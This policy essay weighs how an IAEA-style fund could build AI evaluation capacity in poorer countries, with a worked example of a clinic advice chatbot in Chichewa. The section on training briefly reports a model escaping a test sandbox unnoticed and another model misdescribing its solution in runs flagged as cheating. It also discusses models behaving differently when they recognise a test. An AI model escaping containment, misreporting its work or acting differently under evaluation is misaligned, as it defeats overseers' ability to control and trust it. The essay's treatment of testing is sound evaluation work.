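Supporters of an AI fund can fairly answer that the IAEA didn't wait for mature science either. When it opened in 1957, some shoe shops still X-rayed children's feet to check the fit. The Agency published a manual on the safe handling of radioisotopes the next year. If it had waited for the evidence that regulators have today, hospitals would have used radioactive sources for decades with no international guidance.

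The health evidence in 1957 was poor. Doctors had found extra leukaemia among the atomic bomb survivors by 1952, and in 1957 the British researchers Court Brown and Doll reported it in patients who had received X-ray treatment for a spinal disease. The increase in most other cancers was not yet clear, and scientists had only rough estimates of the survivors' doses. The limits were also too high by modern standards. In 1934 the ICRP's predecessor accepted 0.2 röntgen a day, or roughly 500 millisieverts over a working year. The ICRP had reduced the average limit to the equivalent of 50 millisieverts a year by 1958, and it reduced it again to 20 in 1990.

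Measurement was much further along. An international congress had adopted the röntgen, a unit for the amount of X-rays, in 1928. National laboratories began comparing their standards soon afterwards, and workers on the American bomb project wore film badges that recorded their exposure. A network to bring accurate calibration to poorer countries did not exist until 1976. A trainee in 1957 would have learned a limit that later proved too high, but she could have measured whether a worker's exposure exceeded it.

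The reply is right that regulators can start work before anyone knows exactly how much harm a given exposure does, and that people can teach AI evaluation before it has an equivalent of the survivor study. But the reply doesn't answer the problems of changing scores and evaluation awareness, because radiation protection had reliable measurement 29 years before the IAEA opened.

AI evaluation today more closely resembles radiation protection in the 1920s. Before the röntgen was adopted as a unit, doctors often measured X-rays by how much it took to redden a patient's skin. That amount varied with the patient, the machine and how the doctor judged redness. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller still used it to propose one of the first limits for workers, a hundredth of the skin-reddening dose each month. British radiologists had already issued practical rules about lead screens and shorter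 working hours in 1921. Those rules protected people even though nobody could say precisely how much radiation they stopped.

### Skills that a course can teach now

Like those early rules, the most useful evaluation skills don't depend on a universal unit. The simplest is testing a system for one job against cases with known answers. Medicine has evaluated diagnostic tests this way for generations, and a trainee can learn the method in weeks. It also applies to many of the systems that the poorest countries are likely to use first. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) quotes the UN panel's advice that countries can benefit from systems built for one task, or from open-weight models adapted to local needs.

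Testing in local languages is nearly as ready to be taught, and the people who speak those languages are best placed to do it. Suppose a team writes 300 requests that a health chatbot should refuse or handle with care, in English and in Wolof. If the chatbot gives unsafe answers to 6 in English (2%) and 45 in Wolof (15%), the ministry can't rely on the English results to judge whether it is safe for Wolof speakers. Two native speakers should mark the answers separately. If they often disagree, the team needs clearer marking rules before it can trust either figure. A course could use as an example the test AISI published in June 2026, which covers five languages in text and speech.

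Trainees should also learn to record exactly what they tested: the version, the harness and its settings, the language, the date, and how many times the model refused. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网科技. But it refused in 64% of all episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. A report that gives either escape rate without the refusals is easy to misread. Good records may also become valuable later, as the old dose records did for INWORKS.

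Reading transcripts is more of a craft, and people probably learn it best by working with someone experienced. When peralice first looked at the runs that an automated marker had flagged as cheating, the marker seemed wrong, but closer reading showed that Fable 5.2's description of its solution didn't match the numbers in its code. A fellow who worked through a few hundred transcripts like these with an AISI team would learn things that manuals don't cover.

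Trainees can also check their measurements against one another, much as hospitals do with the IAEA's posted dosimeters. A fund could send ten national teams the same open-weight model, questions and settings, and their scores should nearly match. If one team gets 62% and the rest get about 75%, that team has probably set something up differently, and tracing the difference would be a good exercise. The tools for this already exist, since AISI has released its Inspect testing software and some of the other tools behind its evaluations.

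Paired tests for evaluation awareness also belong in the course, as long as nobody treats them as proof. A trainee can run the same task with and without a line that mentions a test, and a large difference in the model's behaviour is a clear warning. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

The course should not teach trainees to certify that a frontier model lacks a dangerous ability or will behave well when nobody is checking, because specialists with far better access can't yet do either reliably. Trainees can learn to state narrower results correctly. For example, if a chatbot gives no unsafe answers to 300 independent test requests, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate on such requests is below about 1% (three divided by 300). This is useful to know before a clinic opens the service to patients, but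 it holds only if patients' requests are like those in the test and the chatbot answers patients as it answered the evaluators.

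## Which parts of the IAEA approach still transfer?

An AI fund could use most of the IAEA's methods, because few of them need all five of the conditions behind nuclear assistance: state control of the technology, something scarce to withhold, a political exchange, slow technical change and measurable safety. Fellowships and regional teams can transfer almost unchanged. Agreements, safety reviews, comparison exercises, peer review and the scale that sets each donor's share need changes. Control of materials does not work for AI models. The reference laboratory does not work either, because nobody has a standard for correcting safety scores.

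| Element | What it does in nuclear aid | Conditions it depends on most | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written agreement | Binds the recipient to safety standards in whatever it does with the aid | State control, scarcity, measurable safety | Transfers with alteration |
| Safety review before approval | Checks the plan and the regulator before equipment ships | Slow change, measurable safety | Transfers with alteration |
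| Fellowships and training | Give people supervised practice abroad | Scarcity, and slow change for some of the content | Transfers unchanged |
| Reference laboratories | Tie every instrument to one standard | Measurable safety | Fails |
| Comparison exercises | Reveal which teams measure differently from the rest | Measurable safety, in a weaker form | Transfers with alteration |
| Peer review on request | Lets foreign regulators examine a national one | State control | Transfers with alteration |
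| Regional pooling of experts | Shares specialists whom no single country could keep busy | None of the five | Transfers unchanged |
| Voluntary fund with indicative shares | Gives each state a fair amount to aim for | Political exchange | Transfers with alteration |
| Control of materials | Keeps dangerous items with licensed users | State control, scarcity | Fails, except for donated chips |

### Agreements and safety reviews

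An AI fund can't refer to existing standards as the IAEA's agreement does, so its own agreement would have to state the duties explicitly. The agreement could require a ministry to test each service before use, record which version is running, report serious incidents and near misses, and keep the power to suspend the service. A ministry can do all of this without a unit for measuring harm.

Accepting later revisions automatically works for radiation standards because they change slowly. AI tests may change several times a year, so a fairer clause would make a new test apply immediately if the fund pays for it, and otherwise only after six months' notice to the ministry.

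If the model runs on a company's servers, the ministry can't keep these promises by itself. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, raised the problem at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which her government and the United Nations held on 23 November 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". A fund could refuse to pay for any service sold without such a clause. The clause would not stop an agent that attacks a Barbadian bank from abroad. Mottley thought the developer should pay in that case.

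The agreement would cover only what the fund supplies, not models a ministry downloads elsewhere. The IAEA's condition is just as narrow, covering the donated cobalt unit but not a private hospital in the same city.

The review before approval needs a larger change, because a ministry would probably replace any model reviewed at that stage before launch.

The fund could therefore review each project twice. Before approving the grant, its reviewers would examine the arrangements that will last: who can stop the service, who will test it, where patients' records will be kept, and what clinics will do when the service breaks down. Shortly before launch, they would examine test results for the system that patients will encounter. The fund would pay for staff and equipment after the first review and for the national rollout after the second.

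### Who already offers training?

The IAEA's fellowship model still transfers because a fellowship needs little more than a host with something to teach and a guest who can't easily learn it at home. Courses on particular AI models go out of date, but several months of supervised work at a foreign institution would suit AI evaluators as well as it suits medical physicists.

A new fund would start with many training programmes already running. The UN supports a Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which grew out of a call by Saudi Arabia and Kenya. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions, including China, India, Guinea, and Trinidad and Tobago, according to dig.watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). The centres had agreed on a framework for cooperation and started an "offer sheet" listing the services each can provide.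 They were also drafting blueprints for countries without a centre.

The network formally opened in Geneva on 5 July, with members from more than 20 countries. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin is its first German member. According to the institute's announcement (HIIG, 2026), members share expertise, computing capacity, datasets, models and training materials. But the network was still setting up its structures and procedures, so it is too early to judge what a ministry can get from it.

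One of its members' larger courses is Women Elevate, which a UNESCO centre in Saudi Arabia runs online. In its first year 29,000 women registered and 6,000 women from 86 countries finished. The centre reports a completion rate of 89%, which can't refer to everyone who registered, since that rate would be 21%. The course takes 26 hours and leads to a Microsoft certificate. Kenya has used a version of it to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry.

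India offers foreign officials about 10,000 fully funded places a year on nearly 400 courses, some of them about AI. A list from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, includes an AI fellowship for women diplomats and a UNESCO programme that has trained judges and other court officials from over 165 countries.

A new fund should therefore pay for supervised practice in evaluation before basic courses, because such practice is much scarcer. Few of these programmes teach people to test a system, though HIIG comes close by training local experts to assess how AI applications affect the common good. If ten institutions each hosted five fellows for six months at a time, they could train 100 evaluators a year. That is far fewer than the IAEA's roughly 1,600 fellowships, but it would give 50 countries two trained evaluators each in the first year.

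The fund would also need to know which courses work. Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told a meeting of African policy researchers that capacity-building needed "a networked approach". The meeting's themes included common standards for monitoring results. One such standard could be a practical exam, since certificates and completion rates don't show how well graduates can find a chatbot's faults. Graduates of every course would receive the same chatbot with ten planted faults, and the fund would count how many each graduate found.

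### Comparing results without a reference laboratory

A ministry can only compare its failure rate with another team's result, because no laboratory can check that rate the way the IAEA's laboratory checks a hospital's radiation dose.

Governments have started doing this through the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024. The members are government bodies that test advanced models. That year, Belfield listed members from the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the European Union. Kenya also took part in the first meeting, as the only African member.

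In the network's joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests on the same models and look for the causes of any differences in their results. An exercise in 2025 covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The teams used an AI system to mark many of the answers and had people check its marks. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute coordinates it.

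Countries outside the network can read its published methods and results, but it offers them no grants, and its members choose what to test. A fund could pay for ten more countries to join the exercises. The institutes would gain native speakers who can write and mark questions in languages their own staff don't know.

In Geneva in July, Guterres said that "safety travels with the technology" when countries align their tests, according to the United Nations. At Bridgetown he asked for comparable evaluations and common terms, but accepted that no single model of risk management suits every country, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Two ministries can run comparable tests even if they ask different questions about different diseases, as long as both record how they chose the questions and what they counted as a dangerous answer.

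Belfield wants the network to grow into an International AI Agency that would promote research, share benefits and monitor safety. It would run evaluations first, then agree on safeguards, then monitor whether states comply, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Poorer countries could join at the evaluation stage, long before governments agreed on any inspections.

### Peer review and aviation audits

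When a government asks, the IAEA sends senior regulators from other countries to examine that government's nuclear or radiation regulator. The host assesses itself first. The visitors then interview staff, watch inspections and compare what they find with IAEA standards. They leave recommendations, and a team usually comes back a few years later to see what the host has done about them.

Reviewers of a country's AI regulator would not have a full set of standards, but they could learn a lot by asking whether the regulator has ever refused a system, whether it can order a hospital to switch one off, and whether its staff run tests or only read the supplier's documents. A retired drug regulator could ask these questions as well as an AI specialist could, which helps because very few countries have experienced AI regulators to lend.

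When peer review happens only on request, the governments that most need a visit may never ask for one. The Biological Weapons Convention, an extreme example, relies on states to share information voluntarily and has no formal inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that it failed to detect the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, which defectors later exposed. A health ministry is unlikely to hide anything so serious, but it may well prefer not to let foreign reviewers examine a chatbot that has hurt someone.

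The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, had a similar problem. It began voluntary assessments of its members' safety oversight in 1996 and replaced them with mandatory audits in 1999. Private companies build airliners. The manufacturer's home country certifies the design, the airline's country licenses the airline, and ICAO, which doesn't certify aircraft itself, checks whether each government has the laws, inspectors and powers to do its part. It also helps governments fix the problems its auditors find.

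Thailand's case shows how strongly an audit can pressure a government. ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how the country licensed airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO published a formal warning in June, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand created a new regulator, hired British advisers and rechecked its airlines. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017.

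This model suits AI better than the IAEA's in one respect, because it takes private production as given and focuses on what the buyer's government can do. An AI fund could require and pay for an audit of every recipient's oversight, instead of waiting to be invited. It could then use the results to decide how much help a ministry needs and how closely to review its projects.

The penalty would not transfer so easily. Thailand acted quickly because its airlines wanted to land in Tokyo and Seoul, whereas a clinic's chatbot can operate entirely within one country. French President Emmanuel Macron proposed a similar penalty for AI companies in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, arguing that they should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, allAfrica reports. The larger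 signatories could apply that rule with some effect, but it would give the poorest countries little leverage because their markets are small.

AI also has no equivalent of the certificate that a manufacturer's home country issues for an airliner. Even with such certificates, a buyer's government needs the power to act alone. Most other countries relied on the US regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, but after a second fatal crash in March 2019, China, Ethiopia and many others grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

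### Sharing specialists across a region

If ten small countries each need a security tester for five weeks a year, none could justify hiring one alone, but together they have enough work for a full-time job. The IAEA's members already share people in this way. African governments have pooled nuclear training centres and experts under a regional agreement since 1990, and similar agreements cover Asia and Latin America. In aviation, the East African Community's members share safety inspectors.

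AI adds another reason to work regionally, because languages cross borders. A set of test questions in Hausa is useful in both Niger and Nigeria. In July 2026, the UN's digital office announced a collaboration with a regional body, the African Telecommunications Union, on AI capacity and public digital systems, according to UN ODET's *News and Resources*.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at Bridgetown also proposed sharing computers, through regional pools of GPUs funded jointly by governments, businesses and philanthropies. Computers are harder to share than people because a regional data centre needs a host country with reliable electricity, and the other members must trust that country with their patients' records. A tester can travel to the ministry, so the records don't have to move.

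A regional team can test a service and recommend that a clinic stop using it, but only a national authority can order the clinic to stop, so each country still needs at least a small office of its own.

### Would indicative shares work for AI?

An AI fund could adopt indicative shares without a treaty because the shares are voluntary. But without the nuclear bargain, donors would have less reason to pay them.

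If the Global Fund for AI used the IAEA's scale to raise $3 billion, the United States' share would be $750 million and China's almost $450 million. The smallest share, 0.001%, would be $30,000, or $7,500 a year over four years, for a country such as The Gambia.

Neither the United States nor China is certain to contribute. If the United States stayed out and everyone else paid in full, the fund would have $2.25 billion. Without China as well, it would have about $1.8 billion. Some of the remaining countries would also pay late or not at all, but their combined payments could fall short by more than 40% and still reach $1 billion, the bottom of the range Guterres first suggested. The scale of shares is therefore transferable, though the fund is unlikely to collect its money as reliably as the Technical Cooperation Fund does.

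Setting shares by computing power instead of national income would make the fund more fragile, because the United States and China would owe nearly all the money. It might seem fairer, though, since the countries that gain most from AI would pay most.

The largest donors to an AI fund would probably want board seats in return. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its Board of Governors for states with advanced nuclear technology and elects the other 22 with attention to geography. The fund could similarly give its largest donors permanent seats, but not a majority.

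### What safety result could a fund pay for?

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays countries as they reach agreed targets. It has disbursed more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002, according to the United Nations. National committees design the programmes, independent experts review them, and an inspector general investigates how countries spend the money. The milestones Guterres suggests for AI measure capacity rather than safety.

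Disease programmes are easier to audit because their results can be counted. An auditor can compare the number of patients a clinic claims to treat with its pharmacy records, or visit a village to check whether families received mosquito nets. But paying for results can still distort the numbers. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, once paid countries $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating. In 2008, Lim and colleagues compared those reports with household surveys. Governments had reported vaccinating about 13.9 million additional children, but the estimate from the surveys was 7.4 million.

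Incident counts would be an especially bad target for AI. If the fund paid ministries for having few incidents, they would have a reason not to report any. If it paid for each report, they could send in hundreds of trivial ones. Test scores are better, but a ministry that knew the questions could adjust its chatbot to answer them without improving anything else.

The fund could measure how well a ministry catches mistakes by planting some. With the ministry's consent, an outside team would insert 20 wrong answers into a training version of a clinic service, where no patient could be affected, and count how many the staff reported. If they reported 14, the measured rate would be 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 86%. Roughly halving that uncertainty in a second round six months later would take about 80 wrong answers, so the fund should pay for large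 improvements and ignore small ones.

It could also check how quickly a ministry acts. Server logs record when staff changed a model and when they retested it, and the incident file records when a nurse reported a fault and when someone responded. A ministry could falsify these records, but that would take more effort than inflating a number in an annual report. An outsider could check a few cases by calling the nurses.

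These measures show whether the people responsible are attentive, but they don't prove that patients are safer. An aviation auditor can't establish much more than that about a government. A fund could reasonably tie perhaps a fifth of a grant to these measures and pay the rest in advance. If a ministry's whole budget depended on results, it would have to lay off its testers after a bad year, just when it needed them most.

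### Keeping track of donated chips

Nobody can lock up a downloaded model the way a regulator can lock up a radioactive source, but chips are easier to track. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, recording every change of owner and auditing a random sample.

Belfield designed these measures to find secret training projects, but a fund could use a simple version for the equipment it donates. It would record the serial numbers, ask for an annual inventory and visit a few sites. These checks would show whether someone had sold the chips or moved them to the interior ministry, but not how the chips were being used. Control of materials therefore fails as a safety measure for AI and is useful mainly for keeping track of donated equipment.

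### A clinic advice service, from grant to use

Suppose a country asks the fund for an AI service to advise its rural clinics. Most of its nurses work in Chichewa, a language spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries. The country has 600 nurses in 200 clinics, few doctors and nobody who has tested an AI system. A nurse would type a question about a patient and get an answer based on the national treatment guidelines. The figures are invented.

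At the first review, the ministry names a small AI office that can suspend the service without asking the minister. It agrees that the service will advise nurses, not patients, that records will stay in the country, and that every clinic will keep printed guidelines. It also signs up to the four duties: to test, keep records, report and retain the power to suspend. In return, the fund promises an engineer for two years, fellowships for two testers, a small server and rented computing power for adapting the model.

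The engineer downloads three small open-weight models, compares them in Chichewa and chooses one. Xinhua quotes the UN's scientific panel as saying that countries can adapt such models at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully selected local data. The panel considers data the most reusable part of AI capacity and the part that attracts the least investment. Here the most valuable data are the national guidelines and several thousand questions that nurses have asked by telephone, with patients' details removed. According to Boechat, about two billion people were still offline in 2026, so the service also has to work by text message.

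Nurses and doctors then write 600 questions about high-risk topics, such as children's doses and warning signs in pregnancy. The model answers all of them, and so does a group of nurses using only the printed guidelines. Two clinicians mark every answer without knowing which came from the model.

The model gives dangerous advice in 54 cases (9%) and the nurses in 30 (5%). Most of the model's mistakes are wrong doses for children. The engineer changes the service so that it looks up doses in the ministry's official table instead of generating them with the model, and sends questions about newborn babies to the district hospital. On 300 new questions, the service makes two dangerous mistakes (0.7%). The true rate could be as high as about 2.4%, which is about half the nurses' rate.

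This comparison lets the ministry decide without a universal limit on harm, because it only needs to know whether nurses do better with the service than without it. Ten clinics then use the service for two weeks, and each nurse writes down her own decision before seeing the advice. The fund's second reviewers look at those records as well as the test results, and the ministry opens the service to all 200 clinics.

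In the fifth month, a nurse notices that the service has recommended double the correct dose of an antibiotic. The engineer had updated the model the week before and retested it, but the test questions contained no abbreviations. Nurses in a hurry abbreviate "twice a day", and the new version misreads the abbreviation.

She reports the error by text message. The AI office reproduces it that afternoon and suspends all advice on doses, and the clinics go back to the printed guidelines. The ministry informs the fund within 48 hours, the limit that the IAEA's 1960 rules set for major accidents. The fund warns a neighbouring country that uses the same adapted model. The engineer restores the previous version, and the testers add abbreviated questions to their set.

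Nurses have to be able to report mistakes, including their own, without fear of punishment. Aviation also offers a useful precedent for this. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others about errors and near misses, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. At Bridgetown, Guterres asked countries to be more open with each other about serious AI incidents and near misses, Xinhua reports, and that openness has to start with the people who notice the problems.

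The ministry can easily suspend the model because it runs on the ministry's own server. With a closed model, the ministry could stop using the service but could not restore an earlier version unless the company still offered it. The fund should not be able to shut the model down itself, since a distant official might turn off a service that clinics depended on. It can withhold later payments if a ministry refuses to act on a serious fault.

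The fund must also keep paying the staff while the service is suspended. If payments depended on how many questions the service answered, the AI office would lose money each time it suspended the service.

### Do safety conditions burden the poorest countries?

Testing takes time from people whom poor countries can hardly spare. In the clinic example, clinicians might write six questions an hour and mark 30 answers an hour. Writing 900 questions would take 150 hours. Marking all 900 of the model's answers and all 600 of the nurses' answers twice would take another 100 hours. Together, this would take one clinician more than six weeks of full-time work that could have gone to treating patients.

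Donors would also be asking recipients for more than many of them require at home. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector, but most don't require a risk assessment before deployment. And the recipients would have had little say in the rules. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first AI dialogue in July 2026 had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. Mottley complained at Bridgetown that small states often get no chance to comment on rules that affect them.

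According to Xinhua, Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people. She did not conclude that small states should have fewer safety duties. On her view, the testing team is part of the aid, and a ministry that got only the server would receive less help.

Delay has a cost that this reply doesn't remove. Suppose each of the 600 nurses asks five questions a day for 25 days a month, and a tenth of the questions are high-risk. That makes 7,500 high-risk questions a month. If the nurses always follow the advice, dangerous decisions come to:

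| What the nurses use | Rate of dangerous decisions | Number a month |
|---|---|---|
| Printed guidelines only | 5% | 375 |
| The first version of the service | 9% | 675 |
| The corrected version | 0.7% | 50 |

During two months of testing and repairs, the nurses have to rely on printed guidelines. Over a year, the tested service leads to 2 × 375 + 10 × 50 = 1,250 dangerous decisions. If the ministry had launched the faulty version at once and nobody had noticed the fault, there would have been 12 × 675 = 8,100. But if the first version had already been as good as the corrected one, launching at once would have led to only 600, so testing would have added 650.

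Let p be the chance that the first version is as bad as the one in the example. Testing prevents more harm than it causes if

p × (8,100 − 1,250) > (1 − p) × 650

which holds when p is above about 9%. If nurses would notice the faults anyway and the engineer could fix them within three months, the threshold rises to about 35%. For an untested medical service in a language with little training data, even the higher figure doesn't seem demanding. For a tool that sorts a ministry's letters, it probably is, since mistakes do little damage and staff notice them quickly.

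The duties should therefore depend on the possible harm, as the IAEA's did when it exempted very small radioactive sources in 1960. A letter-sorting tool might need one page of records and an afternoon of checks. A clinic service needs the full set of records and checks, and the fund should pay for all of it, including someone to cover for the clinician who writes the questions. Regional teams can also share the work between countries, because a neighbour that also uses Chichewa can use most of the same 900 questions.

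The complaint about double standards is harder to answer. A fund could reduce it by giving recipients half the seats on the committee that writes the tests. Donor governments could also accept the same four duties for AI services in their own public clinics, which would be a much smaller burden for them than for a country with few doctors.
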